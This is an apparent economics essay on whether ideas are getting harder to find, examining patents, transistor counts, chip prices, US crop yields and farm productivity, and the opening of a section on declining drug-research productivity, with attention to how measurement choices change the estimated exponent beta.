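All the evidence from patents depends on a patent in 2016 representing about as much progress as one in 1977, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. In 1982, Congress created a specialist patent appeals court that proved favourable to patent owners, and software later became easier to patent. Firms may have responded by patenting more of their ideas or by splitting one idea into several patents. Growiec and colleagues accept that patents may have grown faster than TFP because the average quality of patents fell, but they also suggest that firms may have a growing pool of ideas that they have not yet turned into products.

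Fort and colleagues argue that the period effects absorb any change in patent law that affects all firms equally. The change leaves the estimated elasticity, η, unbiased only if it had the same proportional effect on every firm. If companies with large research budgets responded most, η would rise without any change in their ability to find ideas. Even if the effect was proportional, easier patenting could account for some of the rise in patents per dollar. It could also have hidden a decline in research productivity, which makes flat period effects weaker evidence about research.

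To account for patent quality, Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis with citations from other firms' patents and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The telephone and typewriter patents score highly on this measure, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Citations and breakthroughs per research dollar both ended above their initial levels, but breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet and then dropped sharply. Fort and colleagues suggest that a new field can produce a burst of ideas and then mature. In the law of motion, this would look like a temporary rise in theta.

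Neither measure completely solves the problem. Fort and colleagues counted citations in the five years after each patent was granted, so all patents had the same time to be cited, but many more new patents could cite a patent from 2005 than one from 1980. The breakthrough measure removes the average for each year before ranking patents, so it cannot detect whether all the patents of one year were less original than those of another.

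The steady link between patents and sales is a stronger reply, since worthless patents should not accompany faster growth. But a patent that only blocks a competitor can also increase its owner's sales. According to the *Asterisk* essay, the 2025 draft of Fort and colleagues' paper found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen. The essay attributes the fall to markets rewarding innovative firms less well than they used to, but a decline in patent quality would also lower that value.

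To allow for differences in patent quality, Growiec and colleagues also used highly cited patents per person, up to 2009. On this measure, the productivity of research labour grew by between zero and 0.8% a year, compared with 1.1% for all patent applications. This makes the increase less certain, but does not turn it into a decline like the one for TFP.

The same doubts apply to the earlier fall in patents per researcher. If firms had come to rely more on secrecy in the 1960s and 1970s, patents per researcher would have fallen even if ideas were as easy to find as before. With theta fixed and lambda at one, no single value of phi can explain both that fall and the later rise. A change in the law or in firms' patenting habits can explain the reversal by shifting theta, with phi unchanged.

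## Semiconductors since 1971

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch. Transistor counts are easier to interpret than patent counts, because changes in patent law can affect what a patent count means, while doubling the number of transistors on a chip means the same thing in 2015 as in 1975. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who soon afterwards co-founded Intel, predicted that the number would double every year. He later changed this to every two years, and engineers call the pattern Moore's law.

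Steady progress in chips is also an argument against measuring ideas by TFP. Alexey Guzey and co-authors, in a critique of Bloom and colleagues, point out that US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. If TFP tracked innovation, American technology would have gone backwards in a decade when chips, crop yields and life expectancy all improved. The oil crisis may explain the fall, but then even ten years of TFP growth can be a poor guide to research. This objection doesn't apply to a series based on transistor counts, where the doubts are about which research to include and how fast the counts really grew.

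### The research behind Moore's law

Chip makers treated each doubling of transistor counts as a target and paid for the research needed to reach it. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide by the wage of skilled workers. This effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts grew by 35% a year. Together, these figures give the 6.8% yearly decline in research productivity and the beta of about 0.2.

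Deciding how much of each company's research to include was hard because some, such as IBM and Samsung, worked on many things besides chips. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the share of each company's US patents that concerned semiconductors. Their narrow measure applies this share to every company. The broad measure applies it only to conglomerates and counts all the research of specialists such as Intel. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms, such as Micron, that concentrate on memory chips or other products.

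| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Implied beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

The Intel figure is the least useful. In 1971 Intel was a young company that did 0.4% of the research in the series, so its budget had far more room to grow than the industry's. Erdil and colleagues warn that in any new field, narrow measures of effort start from a low base and can grow much faster than broad ones. Without the Intel figure, the decline ranges from 4.8% to 7.6% a year.

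Omitting research from the early years would also exaggerate the decline. If the series left out half of the industry's research in 1971 but none in 2014, the true rise in effort was ninefold, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, and beta was about 0.15. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Erdil and colleagues warn that when an industry already spends heavily, doubling its budget may partly just raise the prices it pays. Measured effort would then grow faster than real effort, and beta would again be too high.

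### A growth rate fixed in advance

Transistor counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so Bloom and colleagues set their growth at 35% a year throughout, rather than calculating it for each year or decade. Research productivity in their series is therefore 35% divided by research effort, and every change in its rate of decline comes from research spending or from the wage used to adjust that spending.

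Suppose effort grew by 10% a year until 1992 and by 3.5% a year afterwards, which is consistent with the 18-fold total. The calculated beta would fall from 0.29 to 0.10. But if the true beta was constant, transistor counts should have grown faster before 1992 than after. An analyst who assumes in advance that they grew at a constant rate will miss any such slowdown, and will mistake a change in the growth of effort for a change in beta.

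Assuming a fixed growth rate did not weaken Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that research productivity had fallen, because any slowdown in Moore's law would have strengthened it. They also argue that no plausible error in measuring output could reverse this conclusion, because research effort in their case studies typically doubled every 10 to 15 years. Research productivity would have been constant only if the growth rate of output had doubled as often. But a fixed growth rate removes the slowdowns and accelerations needed to tell whether beta was stable.

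The published version of their paper also measures output using TFP in the semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011. On this measure, research productivity falls by between 3.2% and 6.1% a year, depending on which research is included. This confirms the decline without assuming 35% growth, but the rate is again an average over the whole period. It also depends on price indexes for chips, which economists dispute.

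A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises the same objection as Alston and Pardey to measuring ideas as percentage gains. By 2014, there were 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, and they were adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year.

### Chip generations

Chip makers advance in generations, which they call nodes. Each node traditionally made the smallest features on a chip 30% shorter, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and density doubled. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) shows that the time between nodes has changed twice. The table converts the time between nodes into growth in density, and calculates beta assuming that research effort always grew at its average rate of 6.8%, including after 2014.

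| Period | Time between nodes | Growth in density per year | Implied beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s to mid-1990s | 3 years | 23% | 0.29 |
| Mid-1990s to 2014 | 2 years | 35% | 0.20 |
| 2014 to 2019, Intel | 5 years | 14% | 0.49 |

Before the mid-1990s, transistor counts could grow faster than density because chips also got larger and designers packed circuits more tightly. Memory chips, for example, held four times as much data every three years, although a new node only doubled density.

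A shared timetable sponsored by SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, likely caused the acceleration in the 1990s. It was meant to have suppliers of optical systems, materials, factory equipment and design software ready for the next node at the same time. An international timetable followed. Industry documents later changed the date of the acceleration from 1995 to 1998, but Flamm is persuaded by the case that Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made for the mid-1990s.

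Better coordination makes all research more productive, so it raises theta in the law of motion. If theta had risen once, in 1995, and beta had stayed at 0.29, density growth would have jumped to 35% and then drifted back to about 25% by 2014, when nodes would have been 2.7 years apart. Intel instead introduced nodes roughly every two years until 2014 and then fell far behind that pace. But from 1995 to 2019 as a whole, the fixed-beta path gives just under ten doublings, and the node dates give ten or eleven. These totals are close enough that density alone provides little reason to think beta changed.

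These dates are only a rough guide to real chips. Intel told investors in 2015 that the average area per transistor had fallen by 38% with each node between 2002 and 2012, rather than by half, which means density grew by about 24% a year. Flamm is suspicious of this figure because it was the same for five nodes in a row, which suggests that Intel plotted a trend instead of averaging its actual chips. Not all chipmakers shared Intel's delay. By early 2017 its Taiwanese competitor TSMC was reportedly making chips for Apple on a node it also called 10nm, although many in the industry thought this was only half a generation ahead of Intel's existing node.

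### The end of Dennard scaling

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster. Engineers call the reason Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It works as follows:

1. A new node makes a transistor 30% shorter, so it takes up half the area.
2. The transistor switches with 30% less delay, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its calculations, can run about 40% faster.
3. The transistor needs half as much power.
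4. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so each square millimetre of the chip uses the same power and gives off the same heat as before.

Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004 because faster clocks needed disproportionately more power, and manufacturers could not remove the extra heat without expensive cooling. For years Intel sold nothing faster than 4 gigahertz. It used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

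Extra cores help only if programmers can divide a task between them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, even an unlimited number of cores can make it at most ten times as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law. Heat eventually limited the use of extra cores too. Researchers projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment, a problem they called dark silicon.

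*Eroom's law strikes again* attributes much of the slowdown in computing power to a research effort that could not keep growing fast enough. Heat better explains the 2004 slowdown, since clock speeds stalled while transistor density kept improving. Money more plausibly explains the later delays. A set of the patterned masks used to print a chip cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and an estimated $10 million to $18 million for a 14nm chip. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next node, which left only Intel, Samsung and TSMC making the most advanced processors.

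### Beta before and after the slowdown in performance

Flamm measured the performance of Intel's desktop processors with the SPEC tests, an industry-standard set of programs. Some of the tests run one task at a time, while others run many separate tasks at once and so make better use of multiple cores.

| Growth in performance per year | 1995–2000 | 2000–2004 | 2005–2012 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
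| One task, general programs | 58% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| One task, mathematical programs | 64% | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Many tasks, general programs | 62% | 47% | 25% | 24% |

The first row shows how much the result depends on measured output. The calculation compares 1995–2000 with 2005–2016 and again assumes that research effort grew by 6.8% a year.

1. Convert the growth rates to continuous ones, to match the 35% for transistor counts. The natural logarithm of 1.58 is 0.46, and that of 1.17 is 0.16.
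2. Find the change in effort between the midpoints of the two periods, late 1997 and late 2010. At 6.8% a year, effort rose 2.4-fold.
3. Divide growth by effort. Growth fell 2.9-fold while effort rose 2.4-fold, so research productivity fell about sevenfold, or 15% a year. With growth fixed at 35%, the decline would have been 6.8% a year.
4. Calculate beta within each period. If growth was steady, research productivity fell only because effort rose, so beta is 0.068/0.46, or 0.15, in the first period and 0.068/0.16, or 0.43, in the second.

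Beta more than doubles on tests of many tasks at once, from 0.14 to 0.31, and nearly triples on single-task tests. If beta and theta had both stayed constant, research effort would have had to fall by about 40% over these thirteen years to explain the slowdown in single-task performance. Bloom and colleagues instead describe an ever-growing number of researchers.

The obvious alternative is a drop in theta, because the end of Dennard scaling removed a speed gain that had come automatically with every node. But growth should recover after a drop in theta. The next table starts from the growth of 1995–2000 and compares the measured path with two simple cases. In the first, beta rises to 0.6 in 2000; it has to rise above 0.43, or growth would fall too slowly. In the second, theta falls just far enough to match growth in 2000–2004.

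| Growth in single-task performance per year | 2000–2004 | 2005–2012 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Beta rises from 0.15 to 0.6 | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| Theta falls once, beta stays at 0.15 | 33% | 39% | 43% |

The rise in beta fits much better. Even if theta fell a second time in 2005, growth should have recovered to about 22% by 2013–2016, but it did not. For US TFP, by contrast, a single shift in theta was the simpler explanation.

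But the comparison depends on how fast research effort grew after 2005. If it grew about 2.3% a year from then on, instead of 6.8%, two drops in theta would fit the data with beta still at 0.15. A slowdown in spending that large would be easy to miss in a 43-year average.

The tests are another source of doubt, because SPEC replaced its programs in 2000 and again in 2006, close to the dates when growth appears to slow. On the 2000 programs, single-task performance was still growing by 32% a year between early 2005 and January 2007, although clock speeds had already stalled. On the 2006 programs, growth averaged 17% a year from mid-2005 to late 2012. Growth may really have slowed only around 2007, or the newer programs may have been harder to speed up.

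Density kept improving throughout this slowdown, so researchers find a large break in the mid-2000s if they time programs but none if they count transistors. Before 2004, denser chips were also faster. Afterwards, the same increase in density added less speed, so no fixed formula, such as squaring or taking a logarithm, converts one measure into the other.

### Disputed prices

Price indexes could in principle combine density, speed and everything else buyers value. If a chip twice as good sells for the same price, the quality-adjusted price has halved. Statisticians can build a matched-model index by tracking the price of each model while it is on sale. Or they can build a hedonic index by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as clock speed or memory, and removing the effect of better features from the average price.

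Flamm built a hedonic index from Intel's price lists and compared it with the US government's index, which is probably a matched-model one.

| Fall in processor prices per year | Flamm's index | Government index |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 to December 2001 | 72% | 57% |
| December 2001 to April 2004 | 50% | 47% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | 10% | 25% |
| January 2006 to January 2009 | 35% | 29% |
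| January 2009 to November 2010 | 13% | 11% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | 4% | 4% |

Both indexes suggest that progress had almost stopped by 2014. But Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that processor prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% in the government index. They argue that Intel used to cut the list price of a chip as it aged but largely stopped during the 2000s. A matched-model index then shows almost no change, even if Intel keeps introducing much better chips at the same prices.

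Flamm's index is hedonic too, so sticky list prices alone cannot explain the gap. He thinks findings of continued rapid price declines most likely come from leaving out features that affect a chip's price. He simulated a $10 fall in the price of every kind of processor, after allowing for its features. A model that included only speed estimated a $75 fall because it left out other features that affected manufacturing costs. The simulation shows that this error can be large, but it doesn't measure the error in the real data.

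The disagreement greatly affects beta. Assuming effort grew by 6.8% a year, beta is about 0.12 if prices fell by 42% a year and 1.1 if they fell by 6%. Flamm's own index gives a beta of 0.1 for 2001–2004 and 1.9 for 2010–2014. So beta for chips either stayed nearly constant or rose almost twentyfold, depending on how economists adjust for quality.

Memory chip prices support Flamm's view that progress slowed. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. Yet prices also depend on profit margins, and by 2011 three companies made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM. Processor prices fell more slowly after 2001 partly because margins recovered from depressed levels, and when Intel overtook its rival AMD in 2006, it dropped most of the mid-priced chips from its range.

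Manufacturing costs, unlike prices, don't include profit margins, but Intel has published two incompatible histories of its costs. In 2012 it told investors that the cost of making a transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by 18% a year after 2007. In 2015 it said the cost had fallen by 12% to 18% a year from the early 2000s to 2012, then by 19% a year until 2014. Only the first version shows a slowdown. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from using the actual density of its chips to using a theoretical density. Intel's 2015 forecast that costs would fall by 21% a year was also too optimistic, because the next node was delayed. Spreading the same saving over five years reduces the annual decline to 9.7%.

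### Specialised chips

Bloom and colleagues' research series ends in 2014 and Flamm's performance tests end in 2016, before AI became a leading use for the most advanced chips. If research effort had continued to grow at its average rate, it would now be about 40 times its 1971 level. AI chips do a different job, so their progress does not simply continue either output series.

Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, work that thousands of small processors can share. This is close to the ideal task for a chip with many cores, whereas Flamm's single-task tests are close to the worst. Performance can therefore improve much faster on AI chips than on desktop processors, even if both use the same transistors. The manufacturing slowdown also affected graphics processors, from which many AI chips descend. Nvidia and AMD stayed on the 28nm node for five years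 from 2011 because the next one offered too little saving.

For estimating beta, the turn to specialised chips is mainly a change in what is measured. Designers gain speed by removing functions that a job does not need, and they can remove each function only once. Suppose this makes chips ten times as fast at AI work over ten years, on top of the 16% a year (in continuous terms) that processors achieved after 2005. Specialisation then adds 23 percentage points a year, total growth is 39%, and the calculated beta drops from 0.43 to 0.17. When the gains from specialisation run out, beta returns to 0.43. An economist who joined the two series would find two breaks in the exponent, even though general-purpose chips had been equally hard to improve throughout.

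Specialised designs would mark a new regime if they kept producing gains after the easy savings were gone, so that growth stayed high for the same growth in research. To test this, economists would need to time the same AI tasks on successive chips for many years and count all the research behind the gains. Bloom and colleagues' narrow measure includes only the share of a company's research that matches its patents on semiconductor devices, and at Intel that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The measure could miss much of the work of designing a processor around a particular task or writing software for it. If output included the gains from that work but input excluded its cost, beta would look too low.

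## Crop yields and farm productivity

The choice of which research to count matters even more for crops than for chips. Progress is easy to measure, because a bushel of corn was much the same in 1925 as in 2025. But a crop's yield, the amount harvested per acre, depends on seed, fertiliser, pesticides and farming methods, so economists have to decide whose research was meant to raise it.

### Four crops since 1969

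In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues compared yields with research effort for US corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat from 1969 to 2009. Their narrow measure of effort counts only research on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds research on crop protection, including herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on machinery, farm management and storage.

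| Crop | Rise in effort (narrow / broad) | Yearly change in research productivity (narrow / broad) | Beta (narrow / broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold / 5.3-fold | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 23-fold / 7.3-fold | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton | 11-fold / 1.7-fold | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold / 2.0-fold | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 |

Including crop protection in research effort lowers beta by 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the crop. The yields are the same under both definitions, so the whole difference comes from the growth of effort. Lowering lambda from 1 to 0.75 has a smaller effect, reducing the narrow beta for corn from 7.2 to about 5.7. The broad measure probably matches yields better, because pesticides that prevent crop losses raise yields, as better seed does.

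Cotton has a negative beta on the broad measure because its yield growth almost tripled over the period, while effort rose only 1.7-fold. Over the same years, yield growth fell by more than half for corn and by almost half for wheat. As with cancer research, a positive beta cannot raise research productivity on its own, so if the broad measure is right, something else must have changed for cotton.

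The number of researchers is also in dispute. Alston and Pardey counted wheat breeders directly, in the public and private sectors, and found about 200 full-time scientists with no clear trend since 1970. If research effort was flat, research productivity in wheat fell only as fast as yield growth slowed, by about 1.6% a year. Beta would then be 1.8 instead of 6.8.

Alston and Pardey also measured what the breeders produced. American farmers adopted about 4 new wheat varieties a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of new varieties per unit of research has not fallen since the early 1990s, even when research is measured by a stock of past spending that grew almost fivefold between 1970 and 2017.

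A count of new varieties, like a count of patents, doesn't show how much progress each one represents. Wheat yields grew by only about 1% a year over the century, and more slowly in percentage terms towards the end, so the average new variety must have added less to the national yield than before. Yield growth may miss part of a variety's value, because pests and diseases evolve, and a variety that resists new ones may only keep yields from falling.

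Alston and Pardey also draw on a review of 492 studies, which found that the financial returns to agricultural research are as high as ever. This is compatible with falling research productivity. US farm output was 4.6 times as large in 2007 as in 1910, so a 1% improvement was worth far more. Research could therefore be as profitable as before even if each researcher achieved a smaller percentage gain.

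### Straight lines and exponentials

US corn yields rose from roughly 60 bushels an acre in 1960 to roughly 170 in 2015, or about 2 bushels a year. With a steady gain of 2 bushels a year, growth slows from 3.3% a year to 1.2% over that period. If the number of researchers is also constant, beta is one throughout.

If yields follow a straight line and effort grows steadily, the exponent rises over time. With effort growing by 4.2% a year, as in the broad measure for corn, and lambda at one, beta is 2.3 at the start (1 + 4.2/3.3) and about 4.5 at the end (1 + 4.2/1.2). If the yield had instead grown exponentially from 60 to 170, at 1.9% a year, beta would have been 2.2 throughout. So whether the exponent was stable depends partly on whether yields follow a straight line or an exponential.

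Crop yield growth looks more linear in recent decades. Andersen, Alston and colleagues (2018) report in *A Century of U.S. Farm Productivity Growth* that yields of major US crops grew by 1.81% a year from 1936 to 1990 and by 1.17% from 1990 to 2009. If yields had kept rising by the same amount each year as they did on average in the first period, growth in the second would have been about 1.04%. Growth therefore slowed slightly less than it would have with constant annual gains, so the slowdown is not evidence that absolute annual gains shrank.

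Corn yields since 2015 also fit linear growth better than exponential growth. Ten more years of growth at 2 bushels a year would have brought the yield to 190 bushels in 2025, while growth at 1.9% a year would have brought it to about 205. The actual yield was 179.3 bushels in 2024 and a record 186.5 in 2025, according to the *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026) from the US Department of Agriculture's statistics service (USDA NASS).

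Soybean yields show how hard it is to tell linear from exponential growth over a few decades. Yields rose from 37.6 bushels an acre in 1996 to 53.0 in 2025, according to USDA NASS (2026). The best linear fit to the thirty harvests rises by 0.57 bushels a year, and the best exponential fit by about 1.3% a year. The two fits never differ by more than about half a bushel, while a typical harvest is more than 2 bushels away from both. The exponential fits very slightly better, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

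Neither shape fits the whole century. In *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Farm Productivity Growth, 1910-2007*, Alston, Andersen and Pardey (2016) fitted a cubic curve to the logarithm of each crop's yield and calculated when growth was fastest.

| Crop | Year of fastest growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1962 | 1960–1964 |
| Oats | 1962 | 1959–1966 |
| Rice | 1962 | 1959–1964 |
| Corn | 1963 | 1961–1964 |
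| Barley | 1965 | 1962–1968 |
| Soybeans | 1975 | 1969–1981 |

The growth rate rose for about fifty years and then fell. Under an exponential, it would have been the same every year, and under a straight line it would have been highest at the start. The ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if a cubic were the right shape. A cubic like this allows the growth rate only one peak and makes it fall as quickly as it rose, so it could not show a second surge.

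### Hybrid seed, fertiliser and genetic modification

If the trend in research productivity changed, new kinds of seed and fertiliser are the obvious candidates for the cause. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2024) traces when farmers adopted them and how farm TFP grew. The table combines its TFP figures with Alston and colleagues' estimates of output per acre and research spending, which cover slightly different years. The first figure for research spending is total growth over 1889–2009 minus growth since 1950.

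| Period | Main new crop technology | Growth in output per acre | Growth in farm TFP | Growth in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | Hybrid corn, from the early 1930s | 0.5% | 0.83% | 5.6% (1889–1950) |
| 1950–1990 | Synthetic fertiliser, semi-dwarf wheat and rice | 1.9% | 2.12% | 2.7% (1950–1980) |
| 1990–2007 | Genetically modified crops, from 1996 | 2.0% | 1.16% | 1.2% (1980–2009) |

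American farm TFP hardly grew in the first two decades of the twentieth century, even though public research was already expanding. Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred parent lines, reached farms in Iowa in the early 1930s. But it spread slowly to other regions, which needed varieties suited to their own conditions, and did not cover the whole country until the 1960s.

When an invention spreads slowly, it raises growth for many years, but only temporarily. Suppose a new kind of seed raises yields by 20% on every farm that plants it and takes thirty years to spread. It adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in the average yield until every farm has it, after which it adds no further growth. Measured research productivity therefore rises and later falls, although neither exponent has changed.

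Yield growth peaked at nearly the same time for corn, wheat, oats, rice and barley, so hybrids alone cannot explain the surge in yields. A shared cause, such as cheap nitrogen fertiliser, fits the dates better. Soybeans peaked later, perhaps because they get much of their nitrogen from bacteria in their roots and so gain less from fertiliser.

Fertiliser and breeding also worked together. Semi-dwarf wheat and rice have short, strong stems that can support the heavier heads of grain fertiliser produces. Farmers adopted them fastest between 1940 and 1980.

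Fertiliser complicates any beta calculated from yields, because a farmer who applies more of it gets a higher yield without any new idea. American farmers increased their use of agricultural chemicals by 5.5% a year from 1960 to 1966 and by 8.2% a year from 1969 to 1973, then reduced it slightly from 1981 to 1990. Part of the later slowdown in yield growth could therefore have occurred because this increase ended, in which case the betas for the four crops are too high.

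TFP avoids this problem because it subtracts fertiliser's contribution, but it also surged after 1950. Pardey and Alston attribute much of that surge to a one-time reorganisation of farming. In 1939, American farmers used 65 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules. By 1960, tractors had reduced this to 5 million. Farmers left the land fastest around 1959, and those who remained combined small farms into larger ones that suited the new machines. In the law of motion, the reorganisation would look like a temporary rise in theta.

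Genetically modified crops did not bring a comparable surge. Soybean yields showed no upward trend from 1996 to 2003, when they averaged 37.7 bushels, but they averaged 50.6 bushels from 2018 to 2025. They have grown about 1.3% a year since 1996, close to the 1.2% implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures for 1969–2009. Many of the new varieties were designed to resist insects or tolerate herbicides, so their main benefit may have been saving labour and pesticide. Yield growth might also have slowed without them.

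Private companies and the government each spent about $55 million on agricultural research in 1950, but by 2014 companies spent $9.4 billion and the government $3.9 billion. Total spending grew slowly after 1980, while Bloom and colleagues' measure of seed research for corn and soybeans rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. If companies were moving money from other farm research into seeds, the seed measure would overstate how much harder it became to improve farming as a whole.

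### Break tests on farm productivity

Two groups of economists have argued for years about whether US farm productivity growth slowed. One uses official USDA data. The other, which includes Alston and Pardey, uses data compiled by the University of Minnesota. In an article in the magazine Choices, the second group found a significant slowdown after 1990 in data for 1949–2002.

The USDA's economists objected that researchers who choose a date in advance can miss the true break or find one that isn't there. Ball, Schimmelpfennig and Wang (2012), in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*, therefore let the data choose the dates. They studied the logarithm of farm TFP from 1948 to 2009 as follows:

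1. They tested whether a single straight trend could describe the whole period, using a test that can detect one break, several breaks or gradual drift. It rejected a single trend.
2. They looked for the most likely date of one break, which was 1985.
3. They allowed the level of TFP to jump in 1985 and tried a change in its growth rate at other dates. The best fit was 1974, and 1978 was second.
4. They repeated the first test with both breaks in the model and found no sign of any more.

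In the preferred version of the model, TFP growth fell in 1974 from 1.71% to 1.57% a year, and the level of TFP jumped by about 7% in 1985. But the size and even the direction of the change in growth depend on which breaks the model allows.

| Breaks allowed | Growth before | Growth after | Significant change in growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 1985 | 1.54% | 1.67% | Yes |
| Growth and level in 1985 | 1.57% | 1.50% | No |
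| Growth in 1974, level in 1985 | 1.71% | 1.57% | Yes |

The 1974 slowdown is 2.6 standard errors from zero, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Ball and colleagues chose the date that best fit the data, so the estimate would need to be about three standard errors from zero to be convincing. The 1985 jump is much clearer, at 4.7 standard errors.

Neither break has an obvious connection with research. Ball and colleagues suggest that the 1973 oil shock made machinery that used a lot of fuel obsolete, which their capital data would not capture, and that a 1985 farm law made markets freer. The jump also raised TFP only once, whereas an upward level shift in theta would have made TFP grow faster for years afterwards.

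Andersen and colleagues used the longer Minnesota series, which starts in 1910. They fitted curves and trends with several segments, and strongly rejected a constant growth rate. In their account, the later slowdown was a return to normal after unusually fast growth in the mid-twentieth century. The USDA data begin in 1948, too late to show the acceleration.

The two groups disagree less than their argument suggests. Pardey and Alston list Ball and colleagues among those who denied any slowdown, but Ball and colleagues' 2012 paper reports a small one. For the most recent years in both data sets, the estimates are the same. Ball and colleagues' growth rates for 1990–2000 and 2000–2007 average 1.16% a year, which is also Andersen and colleagues' estimate for 1990–2007. The estimates differ more for the earlier decades, at about 1.8% a year in the USDA data (1953–1990) and 2.1% in the Minnesota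 data (1950–1990).

Average growth since 1990 also depends on the last year of the sample. Farm TFP grew by 3.7% a year from 2007 to 2009, after the Minnesota series ends. Including those two years raises the average from 1.16% to about 1.4%. Growth after 2009 has been close to that average. The USDA's research service (USDA ERS 2024) reports average growth of 1.49% a year for 1948–2021, which implies about 1.3% a year after 2009 if revisions to the earlier figures were small.

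Most of the slowdown disappears when growth is measured in absolute amounts. With farm TFP in 1910 set to 100, the Minnesota data imply gains of about 1 point a year from 1910 to 1950, 4.2 points from 1950 to 1980, 6.1 points in the 1980s and 4.2 points from 1990 to 2007. This resembles Philippon's pattern for the whole US economy, except that the one large increase he finds came around 1933.

### The lag from research to yields

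Agricultural research takes a long time to affect farms. Breeders may need a decade or more to develop a variety, and farmers then take years to adopt it. Its benefits later fade as pests adapt or better varieties replace it. The two most common models for US agriculture spread the effect of a year's research over 35 and 50 years, with the peak many years after the spending.

Alston and Pardey think this undermines Bloom and colleagues' method, which compares research with yield growth over the next five years and treats every gain as permanent. They report that, on US farm data, a model with an immediate, permanent effect gave the absurd result that more research lowered productivity. In their preferred model, unlike in the law of motion, knowledge also wears out. With a constant amount of research, growth eventually stops, because all the research goes into replacing what farmers lose to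 pests and changing conditions.

The lag affects the estimate of beta because agricultural research did not grow at a steady rate. If it had, effort 25 years ago would have been growing as fast as effort today. Research grew by 5.6% a year before 1950, 2.7% from 1950 to 1980 and 1.2% afterwards. The next table shows how much the lag changes the estimate. For each pair of periods, it divides the yearly fall in research productivity between their midpoints by the growth of farm TFP over the same years, with lambda set to one. The last column adds the USDA figures for 2007–2009 to the Minnesota data.

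| Lag from research to TFP | Beta, 1910–1950 to 1950–1990 | Beta, 1950–1990 to 1990–2007 | Beta, 1950–1990 to 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 25 years | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The exponent beta rises by three-quarters with no lag and data to 2007, but is nearly constant with a 25-year lag and data to 2009. A forecaster would draw opposite conclusions about its stability from these two cases, and the farm data are too noisy to show which is right.

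But a long lag cannot explain the surge of the 1950s and 1960s. When Pardey and Alston used the 35-year and 50-year models to estimate the stock of useful research, its growth slowed steadily from decade to decade. This could have contributed to the later slowdown in TFP, but it would also have slowed TFP growth in mid-century. Something else must therefore have caused the surge, such as the reorganisation of farms or the spread of fertiliser and machines.

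Lags also make it hard to date a break in research productivity reliably from crop yields. Suppose all new projects became half as productive in 1970, and that the gains from each project arrive evenly over 35 years. Yield growth would be halfway to its new, lower rate by 1987 and would not reach it until 2005. A break test might place the break in the 1980s, when research productivity did not change, or detect only a gradual drift.

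## New drugs since 1950

New drugs, like new crop varieties, often take more than a decade to get from the laboratory to their users. The number of new drugs per research dollar fell for about sixty years, then stopped falling around 2010. Drug research is therefore a good test of whether a long decline can stop, and of whether a change in the exponent caused this one to stop.

### Eroom's law

In 2012, the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a decline of 7.7% a year. They called this trend "Eroom's law" ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards). In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell puts the total fall between 1950 and 2010 at roughly a hundredfold. The main cause was rising spending,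 since the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010.

Adjusting research spending for inflation instead of wage growth exaggerates the decline. If skilled wages rose 1% a year faster than prices, the number of drugs per researcher fell by 6.7% a year, or about 55-fold over the sixty years.

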